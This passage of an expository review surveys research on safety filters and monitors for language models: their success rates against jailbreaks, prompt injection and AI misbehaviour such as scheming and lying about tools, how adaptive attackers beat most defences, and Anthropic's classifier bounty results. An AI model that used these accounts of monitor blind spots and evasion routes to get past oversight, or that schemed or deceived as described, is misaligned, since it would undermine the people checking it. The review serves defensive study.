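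### Unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour

Outsiders rarely know what a released filter was trained on, so they can't be sure that an attack was left out of its training. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoided this problem by training their own filters on a deliberately narrow set of about 85,000 conversations, then testing them on seven kinds of misbehaviour that the set excluded. These filters read whole conversations, including the AI's replies, so they also apply when the AI is the deceiver.

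Each filter's threshold was set so that it flagged 1% of familiar harmless conversations. A filter built on Gemma 2 9B then caught 90.8% of new examples of familiar misbehaviour. It also caught 82.7% of conversations in which the AI tried to control the user, which probably resembled something in the filter's training data. It caught 49.9% of extreme flattery, 46.3% of successful jailbreaks and 37.1% of scheming, in which the AI mentions in its written reasoning that it may be under test and plans for a harmful outcome later. It caught almost nothing else: 2.8% of conversations in which the AI concealed its use of tools, 0.6% of those in which it lied about missing or failed tools, and none of the insecure code.

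The average for the seven unfamiliar kinds is about 31%. The paper's headline figure of 38.8% also includes the familiar misbehaviour. Training five copies of the filter and using their highest score did not help, because the copies nearly always agreed.

Feng and colleagues also tested whether the training set was too narrow, and whether a sceptical filter trained on many kinds of deception would learn what they have in common. For each kind of misbehaviour, they trained one filter on the original data plus all six other kinds. They compared it with six separate filters, each trained on the original data plus one other kind, and counted a conversation as caught by the six if any of them flagged it. If variety itself teaches a filter something general, the single filter should catch more than the six together.

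The single filter trained on six kinds of misbehaviour clearly caught more of the seventh than the six separate filters did when the seventh was scheming or concealed tool use. For most of the other kinds, the two approaches caught similar shares. The comparison is a little unfair to the single filter, because each separate filter could flag 1% of harmless conversations, so the six together may have had a false-positive rate of up to 6%. Training on varied misbehaviour may therefore help more than the result suggests, but six kinds were plainly not enough for the filter to recognise the seventh reliably.

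### Released filters and new attacks

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten released filters on public prompts and on 145 newly written ones. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as business or research. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, the filter with the best overall accuracy, correctly classified 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop in accuracy, 6.5 percentage points.

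Young suspects that some filters were trained on the public prompts. That is plausible, but the two sets also differ in other ways. A filter should block 135 of the 145 new prompts, while the public set includes hundreds of harmless conversations, on which a lenient filter does well. The new prompts may also be subtler. The 57-point drop is therefore a poor estimate of how much novelty alone lowers a filter's score, but it is a good reason to distrust a ranking based on public prompts.

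In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested ProtectAI v2 and two sizes of Meta's Prompt Guard 2, with 86 million and 22 million parameters. He set each filter's threshold to block 1% of the harmless prompts in a dataset of direct injections, then kept that threshold when he tested the filter on other material, including different attacks. The last column of the table shows results for a general language model that he asked to judge the same messages.

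| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt Guard 2, 86M | Prompt Guard 2, 22M | General model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 55% | 53% | 84% | 31% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 14% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Scams and misinformation hidden in documents, missed | 65% | 22% | 90% | 47% |
| Other commands hidden in documents, missed | 69% | 69% | 97% | 81% |
| Harmless documents blocked | 40% | 15% | 3% | 0.1% |

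All of the filters did well on jailbreaks, which probably resemble their training data. They did worst or nearly worst on hidden commands that change what the model does without containing anything harmful, such as an order to reply in another language. The recruiter faces this kind of attack, since "approve this candidate" contains nothing harmful. ProtectAI v2 did worse than chance on these documents, blocking 40% of the harmless ones but only 31% of those with a hidden command.

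Biswas found that Prompt Guard 2 missed attacks because its scores depended mainly on whether the text sounded harmful, and hardly at all on whether someone had planted it in a document. ProtectAI v2 gave a set of harmless-sounding commands an average score of 0.52 when they stood alone and 0.07 when they were inside ordinary documents. A check with different kinds of surrounding text showed that the extra length did not cause the drop. When Biswas gave the documents to two small language models with no other defence, about two in five of the planted instructions worked, and those the filters had missed worked about as often as those they had caught.

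The paper's title refers to the filters' confidence. In every test with enough misses to measure, the filter gave the attacks it missed an average probability of at least 99% of being "not an attack". This is largely because the thresholds for blocking were very low. ProtectAI v2 blocked anything with an attack probability above 2.8%, so every attack it missed had a "not an attack" probability of more than 97%.

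A better measure is the average score across all attacks, including those the filter caught. The larger Prompt Guard 2 model gave harmless-sounding commands in documents an average attack probability of about 0.3%. An operator who sent only inputs with borderline scores to a human reviewer would therefore send hardly any of these attacks.

### Specialised filters and general models as judges

A general language model is trained on a lot of text about fraud, persuasion and computer security. If an understanding of these subjects helps detect new attacks more than training on old attacks does, a developer might do better to prompt such a model to judge whether a message is deceptive than to train a special filter.

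Fomin compared the two approaches using the same model, Llama-3.1-8B. In one, the model answered as a judge. In the other, a filter read the model's activations, with each test dataset left out of the filter's training. The table gives their results on instructions hidden in documents and tool results.

| Method | Hidden instructions caught | Harmless prompts blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, basic question | 11.0% | 1.4% |
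| Judge, told about hidden instructions | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Judge, shown three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Judge, told to act as a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |
| Trained filter | 68.2% | 3.4% |

At nearly the same false-positive rate, the trained filter caught 68% of the attacks and the best usable judge caught 46%. Both relied on the same model, so its activations contained information about the attacks that was missing from its answers. The judge's results depended heavily on the wording of the question. With the security-analyst wording, it caught most attacks but also blocked 91% of harmless emails in one dataset. On plain harmful requests, the judge with the basic question caught 86% and the filter caught 70%.

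Biswas used a different model, Qwen2.5-7B, and got a result more favourable to judges. On harmless-sounding commands in documents, the judge's AUC was 0.91, while the three specialised filters scored between 0.42 and 0.63. The judge ranked these attacks well but still missed 81% of them, because its threshold had been set on short prompts and was far too high for documents. It blocked only 0.1% of harmless documents. An operator could correct the threshold using a sample of harmless documents, without any examples of attacks.

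Feng and colleagues also tested a judge, Gemma 2 9B, which they trained to follow instructions in general. They gave it written principles and asked it to rate how well each conversation followed them. It caught about 14% of misbehaviour across the seven unfamiliar kinds, less than half as much as their trained filter. The judge gave very bad ratings to a few harmless conversations, so keeping false positives to 1% required a threshold that let most misbehaviour through. It caught more concealed tool use than the filter did, 14.7% compared with 2.8%.

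These judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and much more capable models are now available. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports results for SelfDefend, a defence that uses a stronger judge, one of OpenAI's GPT models. SelfDefend caught 99% of attacks of one type while blocking 4% of ordinary harmless prompts. But it also blocked 55% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a shopkeeper's question about how shoplifters work. A business whose customers often ask such questions could not use SelfDefend at that setting.

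A judge follows instructions, so unlike a simple classifier, it can also be misled by instructions in the message it is judging. When Biswas added text addressed to the judge, it missed 81% of attacks, up from 71%. The same text made the specialised filters much better at catching the attacks, presumably because it looked like the injections they had trained on. Similarly, Young found that two specialised filters that are themselves language models sometimes responded to a harmful request by writing the harmful content instead of giving a verdict. One of them was Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B, the filter whose accuracy had dropped least on new prompts.

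Neither approach is clearly better at present. The judges' rankings seem to carry over well to at least some new attacks, but turning those rankings into verdicts requires harmless examples from the setting where the judge will be used.

### Detectors trained without any attacks

Two groups report much better results with detectors whose training data contained no jailbreaks at all. Both rely on a safety-trained model already refusing most plainly harmful requests. A jailbreak disguises such a request to get it past the model's refusal. The detectors look for traces of the original request in the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation, so in principle they don't need to recognise the disguise.

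Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, worked with models that take images as well as text. They used 100 pairs of undisguised safe and unsafe questions to train a small classifier for each layer, which estimates how likely the model is to be treating an input as unsafe. Together, the classifiers give each input a list of probabilities, one per layer. They then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses data and tries to rebuild it, on the lists from 320 safe inputs. It learns to rebuild such lists accurately, so a large error suggests that the input is unlike the safe ones.

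The detector was tested on three models and five published attacks. Three of the attacks (MML, JOOD and HADES) manipulate what the text or image contains, and the other two (VAJM and UMK) make small changes to the image's pixels. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught between 99.8% and 100% of each attack on every model. Two existing detectors that also read a model's internal signals caught from none to all of them, depending on the attack and the model.

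These numbers are extremely good, but they depend on which harmless inputs the researchers used. The harmless questions in that test all came from one dataset and most of the attacks from another, so differences between the datasets could have made the task easier, as in Fomin's experiments. When Liang, Xu and colleagues switched to a second set of harmless questions, the average AUC fell from 0.9999 to between 0.968 and 0.982, which is still high. But on all three models, the average error for these questions was above the threshold the researchers had chosen for practical use. On LLaVA, for example, the average error was 0.107 and the threshold was 0.075. The detector would therefore have blocked a large share of the second set.

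Zhang and colleagues track a prompt through the layers of a text-only model, using 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts as references. At each layer, they rank all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then average the ranks of the ten closest harmless ones. The average is 5.5 if those ten are the closest overall, and 45.5 if 40 harmful prompts are closer. The sequence of averages shows whether the new prompt stays close to harmless ones from layer to layer. Jailbreaks typically start close to harmful prompts and drift towards harmless ones in the later layers. An anomaly detector trained only on sequences from harmless prompts flags unusual sequences.

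The researchers tested ten attacks (AutoDAN, DrAttack, GCG, IJP, JailJudge, PAIR, PAP, SAA, TAP and Zulu) on each of four models. The method's average AUC was 0.940 and its lowest was 0.835, and its results were much more consistent than those of the seven existing defences in the comparison. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught 95% of GCG attacks on Llama2-7B. It also blocked only 2% of harmless prompts containing alarming words, which SelfDefend had handled badly.

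The test prompts shared two sources with the reference prompts. The harmless prompts with alarming words came from a collection that also supplied 200 of the 800 harmless references, which probably helped the filter. All the jailbreaks started from requests in AdvBench, which also supplied some of the harmful references. The AdvBench overlap seems to matter less. When Zhang and colleagues drew the references from one harmful and one harmless collection at a time, AUC was 0.88 to 0.89 with AdvBench and 0.82 to 0.93 with another harmful collection that had no such connection to the test.

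A false-positive rate of 5% is also far too high for most services. The imaginary service with a million messages a day would block about 50,000 harmless ones to catch 95 of its 100 attacks. At the 1% rate used by Liang, Xu and colleagues, it would still block about 10,000 harmless messages.

Still, this is the best evidence that a filter can catch attacks without having trained on anything like them. It supports one of the hopes behind sceptical filters, since both detectors mostly learn what is normal and treat departures as suspicious. But all these attacks conceal a request that the model would otherwise recognise as harmful. The recruiter's hidden command contains no harmful request, so it may leave no such trace, and neither group tested that kind of attack. The method also works only if the operator can read the recipient's activations, which rules out people and most models that a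 company rents.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar messages

A filter that can't classify new attacks reliably might still detect that a message is unfamiliar and decline to classify it. The mathematical guarantees for filters that abstain in this way require large batches of messages and a known class of rules. Practical systems use rougher measures of how unfamiliar a message is.

Feng and colleagues tried two methods that worked fairly well. *Perplexity* measures how badly a language model trained on harmless conversations predicts the words of a new conversation. *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a conversation's activations lie from the average for harmless training conversations, relative to how much those activations normally vary in each direction. A difference of 10 counts as 1 in a direction where the training data have a standard deviation of 10, but as 5 where the standard deviation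 is 2.

With the false-positive rate on familiar conversations kept at 1%, adding both measures to the filter's score raised the share of jailbreaks caught from 46% to 70%, and the average for the seven unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour from 31% to 39%. A small model with such detectors did at least as well as a filter about 20 times larger without them. But the filter with both measures still caught less than 3% of the insecure code and of each kind of deception about tools. A lie about a failed tool call may differ from an honest report by only a few words, and perplexity averages those words with the ordinary ones around them.

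Harmless messages can also be unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues translated safe conversations into Swahili, which was not in the training data. The filter flagged none of them on its own, but 98.4% when combined with Mahalanobis distance. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data reduced this to 7.6% without lowering the share of misbehaviour it caught. The filter flagged 10.9% of the Swahili conversations when combined with perplexity alone, but this improved its detection of misbehaviour less.

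The problem is easy to fix once somebody knows that Swahili speakers are having it. Until then, nearly every message they send goes to a reviewer, and the same will happen to the next group whose harmless messages look new. The 1% false-positive rate that the developers chose covers only the kinds of harmless conversation they already had, so it doesn't show how often the filter will wrongly flag these people.

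### Retraining after the first examples

The other fallback is to accept that the filter will miss new attacks and to repair it quickly when it does. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng and colleagues proposed retraining a filter on a few examples of each new attack. In *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), Yang, Fu and colleagues combined this retraining with a detector of unfamiliar messages. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator whose customer-service assistant uses a language model.

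In the first test, LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter from Meta, blocked 72% of 100 plainly unsafe prompts. It blocked 50%, 20% and 12% of the same prompts under three different disguises.

Yang and colleagues' own filter is much smaller, with 137 million parameters, and uses Mahalanobis distance to identify unfamiliar prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks from ten attack types, and the published results imply that it also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. This is better than Feng and colleagues' result, but the tests differ. Yang and colleagues had used about 17,000 other jailbreaks in training to teach the filter what an unfamiliar prompt looks like, so jailbreaks in general were not new to it. They also did not test unusual harmless prompts, which were the main problem in the Swahili experiment.

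For each attack type, the researchers then retrained the filter on one flagged example at a time and tested it on 50 others. The filter reached its best detection rate after 2 to 38 examples (median 2). LlamaGuard, retrained the same way, needed 4 to 44 (median 4). Disguises that wrap a request in a standard template were the easiest to learn, while encoded text and translation into Zulu took longer. The filter's performance on ordinary prompts hardly changed.

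In a further test, Yang and colleagues trained a single filter on all ten attacks in sequence, and it ended up blocking every test example. They tested it on each attack right after training it on that attack, so the result doesn't show whether the filter could still catch the first attack after learning the tenth. Discriminators in GANs often lose the ability to detect earlier fakes as they train on new ones.

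A filter can also learn the wrong rule from a few examples. Every Zulu prompt in the retraining data was an attack, so the filter may have learned to block Zulu. The ordinary prompts used to check whether retraining had damaged the filter resembled those in its original training, so they would not have revealed such a mistake. This is Fomin's problem on a small scale, because the new data again contain only one class. Adding harmless Zulu messages would be an obvious precaution.

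Retraining also requires someone to decide which unfamiliar messages are attacks. In the experiment, every retraining example was a known jailbreak. At the hypothetical service, a detector with the same error rates would flag about 35,000 harmless messages a day along with perhaps 95 attacks. If the filter were retrained to block everything flagged, it would soon block many honest users. The operator needs reviewers, a stronger model or evidence of harm to choose the retraining examples.

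If the filter misses a new attack and nothing else stops it, the first training example comes from someone the attack has already harmed. Suppose a fraudster sends a new kind of message to 1,000 people an hour, the first complaint reaches the operator after five hours, and retraining takes ten minutes. More than 5,000 people will have received the message before the new filter is ready. Halving the retraining time would spare about 80 of them, while learning of the attack an hour earlier would spare 1,000.

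Quick retraining helps most against attacks that criminals repeat many times, especially when many organisations share one filter, because the first victim's report then protects the others. It does nothing against an attack made once on a single valuable target, such as an AI agent with access to a company's bank account. The operator can sometimes prevent even the first successful attack if its own testers discover the method before a criminal does, or if the filter holds an unfamiliar message for review. When an attack aims to change what a person believes, the victim may never report it, because someone who has been misled doesn't know there is anything to report.

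## Tests by attackers who adapt, and filters in use

Real attackers change their methods in response to a filter, which a test on a left-out dataset doesn't capture. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences for language models against attackers who could adapt to each one. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences.

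Some attackers were programs that revised their messages based on the defended system's responses, and others were people who did the same by hand. Nasr and colleagues gave the programs ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence would hold at all. They deliberately did not study the resources needed to break it.

### Detectors, and models trained on known attacks

Four of the defences were stand-alone detectors: Protect AI, Prompt Guard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The first three are small classifiers trained on harmless prompts mixed with known attacks. Google has not published the design of Model Armor. The tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker plants an instruction to divert an AI agent from its office tasks.

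The table gives results for an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The fixed attack is a template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive program could make up to 800 attempts in each case, and the last column covers only the cases where it succeeded.

| Filter | Ordinary tasks completed | Success rate, fixed attack | Success rate, adaptive program | Median attempts to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
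| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Every filter made the attacker work harder, but only by a factor of about 1.6 to 3.5. PIGuard resisted the attacker best, but it interfered so often that the agent completed 39% of its ordinary tasks instead of 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the remaining protection would last if such a filter were tuned to an acceptable false-positive rate. Prompt Guard interfered little with ordinary tasks but also did little to hinder the attacker.

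The program received the detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and outsiders often don't have access to that score. More than 500 people entered a competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, without knowing which model they faced or whether it had a defence. At least one entrant beat each challenge, though most individual submissions failed. On the Prompt Guard challenge, between 1% and 24% of submissions worked, depending on the model. On the 29 challenges that both people and the program attempted, people as a group succeeded on all 29 and the program succeeded on 69%.

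Secrecy helped a little with MELON, a defence that relies on a check meant to be hidden from the attacker. With one model as the agent, the attack program succeeded 76% of the time without details of the design and 95% of the time with full details.

For three other defences, developers trained the recipient itself, rather than a separate filter, on known attacks, hoping it would learn to resist new ones. The adaptive program succeeded every time against two, Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The third, Meta SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive program raised it to 96%. Putting PIGuard in front of Meta SecAlign lowered the rate to 64% and raised the median number of attempts from 37 to 93, so combining defences helped somewhat, but not enough to rely on.

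Nasr and colleagues compare these results with image classifiers, where training on attacks prepared in advance also failed. Only training on attacks optimised against the current model gave real robustness, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. A sceptical filter is trained in roughly that way, so the failures of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign are not direct evidence against it.

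DataSentinel's developers trained its detector in a minimax game, in which the detector learns to withstand the most damaging inputs that an opponent can find. The detector has a small task to do while it reads a message, and if it fails to do the task, the system concludes that the message has hijacked it. The developers reported that it missed almost no attacks, including some adaptive ones. Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case. Their program made the model receiving the messages do a different task from the one its user had set, with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as for an undefended model. The program failed badly at first, then found a few messages that partly worked and quickly improved them.

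The test covered only one pair of tasks, judging the mood of a text and spotting spam, so the result may not apply to every filter trained against a deceiver. But like the repaired Go programs, DataSentinel did very well against the opponent it was trained against and very badly against a new one.

### What a fixed test measures

When the agent ran on GPT-5 Mini, AgentDojo's fixed attack never worked, even without a filter. The adaptive program succeeded 75% of the time. With that agent, every filter would have gotten a perfect score on a fixed test, even one that blocked nothing.

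Another difference is that a fixed test measures the share of attacks that succeed, whereas an adaptive attack measures whether an attacker can eventually find one that does. Suppose the recruiter's filter blocks 99% of the messages a candidate might write to get the same hidden instruction through. A test on 1,000 of these messages, written beforehand, would give an attack success rate of about 1%. If attempts were independent, a candidate who kept sending new messages would have an even chance of getting at least one through after 69 attempts, and a chance of more than 99.9% after 800.

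Nasr and colleagues found that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break. A failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works, since it shows only that one attacker failed with a given budget. Carlini and Wagner reached a similar conclusion about image detectors in 2017, and Nasr and colleagues argue that language-model defences are now tested less rigorously than image defences were then.

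### Training examples from written rules

The strongest case for trained filters comes from Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. They are larger than most of the detectors Nasr and colleagues tested, and they cover a much narrower subject, which in the published tests of the classifiers was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Anthropic can generate a large and varied training set from its written rules about allowed and forbidden content, which it calls a "constitution". Suppose the rules cover 50 kinds of content and a language model writes 20 requests for each. Translating these 1,000 requests into ten languages and rewriting each version in ten styles, some copied from known jailbreaks, produces 100,000 requests. The label comes from the rule that produced the original request, so translating or rewriting the request doesn't change it. The developers also add harmless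 questions written by a contractor to make the filter less likely to block too much.

No deceiver takes part in this training, so these aren't sceptical filters in the strict sense. They also generalise differently, by learning to recognise the forbidden subject. The disguises in the training data are mostly known ones, but the filter can still recognise an answer about nerve agents if a new trick produced it. This wouldn't help the recruiter, because his attackers want a model to approve a candidate, which involves no forbidden subject.

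Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* describes two tests in which people chose or invented their methods of attack after training, so the developers could not have put those methods in the training data. In the first, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

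Anthropic then built a more lenient version. On 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In February 2025 the company opened it to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. By Anthropic's count, 339 people got past the first question and four got past the eighth, all of them on the last two days. One of the four had a universal jailbreak, and another came close. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

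The public test was harder on the filter than real use in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone with a dangerous recipe could find out only by trying it. Anthropic also left the filter unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have retrained the filter on the first successes. But the test doesn't show that nobody can get past the filter. The low success count, four out of 339 people, depends on requiring one method that works on every question, and an attacker who needs only one answer has an easier task.

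### Judging the answer with its question

The 2025 system had one filter for the user's message and another for the model's answer, and neither had access to the other's text. Testers found ways to make the message and the answer each look harmless alone. An answer in coded language may look harmless without the request that set up the code. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, from January 2026, replaces the two filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the message and then evaluates the answer in that context as the model writes it.

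This filter has more information than an input filter because it also examines the answer. A sceptical filter that must decide before the recipient acts has no answer to examine. Waiting for one is safe only if the answer does no harm until someone receives it, which is true of a chatbot's reply but not of an AI agent's bank transfer.

The researchers compared designs by offering maximum bounties of $25,000 to $35,000 and counting serious failures. They counted a failure as serious if a single jailbreak got answers to more than five of eight questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

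| Design | Serious failures | Attempts | Failures per million attempts | Live traffic refused | Running cost, older design = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older: message and answer judged separately | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 28 |
| Final: cascade using internal states | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

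The improvement from 13 failures to 2 is less certain than it looks. At the older design's rate, testers would have found about four failures in 226,000 attempts, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about one time in five. The three newer designs together had 8 failures in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 at the older rate, and chance is a less likely explanation for that difference. The test conditions also changed, because the researchers raised the rewards, replaced four of the eight questions and protected different models.

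The time testers spent is another measure of difficulty. Four of the jailbreaks against the older design got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported spending 27 hours on average to find each one. Only one jailbreak against the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours to find.

Jailbreaks can also make the model less useful to the attacker. The researchers used a set of difficult science questions to test two jailbreaks that hid both the request and the answer. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% of the questions right, but only 32% with one jailbreak and 49% with the other. This loss of accuracy gives some protection, though the gap between the two suggests that a patient attacker could find a jailbreak that reduces accuracy less.

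The older design refused only 0.073% of traffic in the comparison above, so the gain from replacing it may be much smaller than the published drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%. For the service with a million messages a day, moving from the older design to the final one would mean about 500 refusals a day instead of 730.

### Cheap checks first, and the model's own activations

An exchange classifier is expensive to run because it processes every word of every conversation. The two-stage cascade saves money by having a small model screen everything and a larger model check only what the small one flags. The small model can flag far too much harmless text without annoying users, because a flag triggers a second check rather than a refusal.

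The small model costs about a third as much to run as the large one and passes about a tenth of the traffic on to it. Together they cost 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much as sending everything to the large model. The small model accounts for 77% of that, so any further saving has to come mainly from making it cheaper to run.

The final system uses a linear probe for this. Like Fomin's filters, the probe computes a score from a weighted sum of the guarded model's activations, but it scores every token (a word or part of a word) as the model reads and writes. The model already computes these activations, so the probe adds little computation. The researchers estimate that a probe on a mid-sized open model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate filter.

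Training the probe raises a labelling problem, because the label applies to the whole exchange. A harmful answer may begin with two harmless paragraphs, and a harmless answer may begin with the same two. Ordinary training would push the probe to call that shared opening 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers instead give each position t a weight in training that depends on the probe's own score z there:

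weight at t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions)

If three stretches of an answer score −3, −1 and 2, their weights are about 0.6%, 4.7% and 94.6%. The probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, and it learns mainly from the passage with the highest score. A confident false alarm in a harmless answer gets a large weight, so it incurs a large penalty in training. The researchers also average each score over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger a refusal.

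They tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose messages were not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks got through, close to the result for a separate filter built on Claude Haiku 4.5. Holding out testers is stricter than a random split but weaker than holding out a family of attacks, since two testers can easily use the same trick.

The probe and the separate filter make different mistakes, so combining them worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the separate filter, and the system judges those exchanges by a weighted average of both scores. In their experiments, the researchers chose the weights using the test data itself, which slightly inflates the combination's results, but equal weights worked almost as well.

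Reading activations also reduces the computing-power gap between a fast filter and a slow model, because the probe can use whatever the model has computed. But if the probe misses an attack, the second stage still won't examine it.

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious failure, after 30 hours, and no jailbreak that answered all eight questions at the required level of detail. The earlier two-stage system gives a reason for caution. Its bounty programme also produced no jailbreak that answered every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. The count of five serious failures excludes these jailbreaks. A bounty programme measures what its participants can do for the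 money on offer, and they may not be the most capable attackers.

### Watching across attempts

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an automated attack had beaten filters of this kind, and it concluded that defenders must also watch for patterns across many attempts.

An adaptive attacker usually fails many times before succeeding. Suppose a filter refuses 0.05% of an ordinary user's messages and 90% of an attacker's early attempts. If refusals were independent, an ordinary user would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of three or more refusals in 100 messages, while an attacker would have a 95% chance of reaching three within four attempts. Nasr and colleagues' program typically needed 21 to 46 attempts to get past a detector, so an operator who reviewed accounts after three refusals could often step in before the first success.

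Anthropic has already used a version of this rule to count genuine attempts in its bounty programme. It included only users with a refusal rate above 5%, a hundred times the rate in ordinary traffic. In 2025 it proposed investigating users who repeatedly set off the filter and retraining on what those users had found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists both filters that block immediately and monitoring that reviews records afterwards among the controls on the company's internal use of its models.

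Mistaken refusals of an honest user's messages aren't independent, however. A toxicologist or a security engineer may set off the filter every day, so a rule based on three refusals would repeatedly send them to a reviewer. Attackers can also avoid leaving a trail by spreading their attempts over many accounts, and the operator then has to link messages by their content. An instruction planted in a web page isn't tied to any account. If the filter is public, as Prompt Guard is, an attacker can practise on a private copy and send only the finished message.

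Monitoring across attempts therefore works best for a company that keeps its filter private and knows its customers. It can also make an imperfect filter more useful. A filter that blocks 90% of attempts is poor protection if attackers can keep trying indefinitely, but it may be quite good if three blocked attempts lead to an investigation.

### Filters in use during 2026

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak that led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to find weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the controls lasted 19 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go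 to an older model instead of being refused. Anthropic acknowledged that the filter also flags harmless coding requests more often.

This quick, large-scale retraining worked against the technique that prompted it. But the 99% detection rate is for a known attack and doesn't show how well the filter would detect the next one. Anthropic seems to accept this, since it also opened a programme for outsiders to report further jailbreaks.

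A month later the company loosened a different filter. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. If the company removed only blocks it judged unnecessary, then at most about one in seven of the earlier blocks were justified. When attacks are rare, most blocks are likely to be false positives. A filter that is strict in a laboratory test may therefore be loosened once paying customers use it.

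A filter also protects only the traffic that passes through it. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes 11 months in which Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors while its bioweapon filters were off. Better generalisation would not have helped there. The 2026 classifiers' developers had warned of a related problem from their own tests, in which software bugs sometimes worked as well as a jailbreak.

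On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse filters. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes his explanation that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The essay also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the next model. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) explains that this delay is meant to give the company time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment.

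Filters have to meet a higher standard as models improve, because an attack that gets through does more damage when the model's answers are better. If a new model's help were ten times as dangerous, a filter would have to let through a tenth as many attacks to keep the expected harm the same. So the pause doesn't mean that the filters had got worse. It is still strong evidence against treating the problem as solved, because it came from the developer with the best published results and delayed products that the company wanted to sell.

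### What a higher price buys

Nasr and colleagues' results are compatible with Anthropic's because they measured different things. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a well-equipped attacker could get through, and found that one could get past most of the defences, usually within a few dozen attempts. Anthropic measured how long it would take, and recorded one serious failure in 1,736 hours for its final system. A filter that makes an attack take a month instead of an afternoon will stop most people who try, and Nasr and colleagues think even the weaker detectors are worth having against casual attackers.

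Whether the extra work is enough depends on what the attacker stands to gain. Hardly anyone would spend 1,700 hours getting past the recruiter's filter, so a filter as strong as Anthropic's would serve him well. But the filters he can get are more like Prompt Guard, which a determined candidate with a program could beat in an evening. A group that wants a biological weapon may have the time and money, and might need to succeed only once.

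Attacks also take less effort if attackers share what they find. A universal jailbreak that may take one person a hundred hours to discover can be copied in a few minutes. Fast retraining and monitoring can limit how long a jailbreak works, but they can't undo an answer the model has already given.

Hours of human work are an unstable measure of how hard a filter is to beat. The final system failed seriously once in 198,000 attempts. If a program could make equally good attempts for one cent each, finding that failure would cost about $2,000. The programs in Nasr and colleagues' tests were not yet that good, since people as a group beat challenges that the search program could not. But the experts who beat the two-stage system already used automated tools, and progress in AI makes leaks both more dangerous and cheaper to find.
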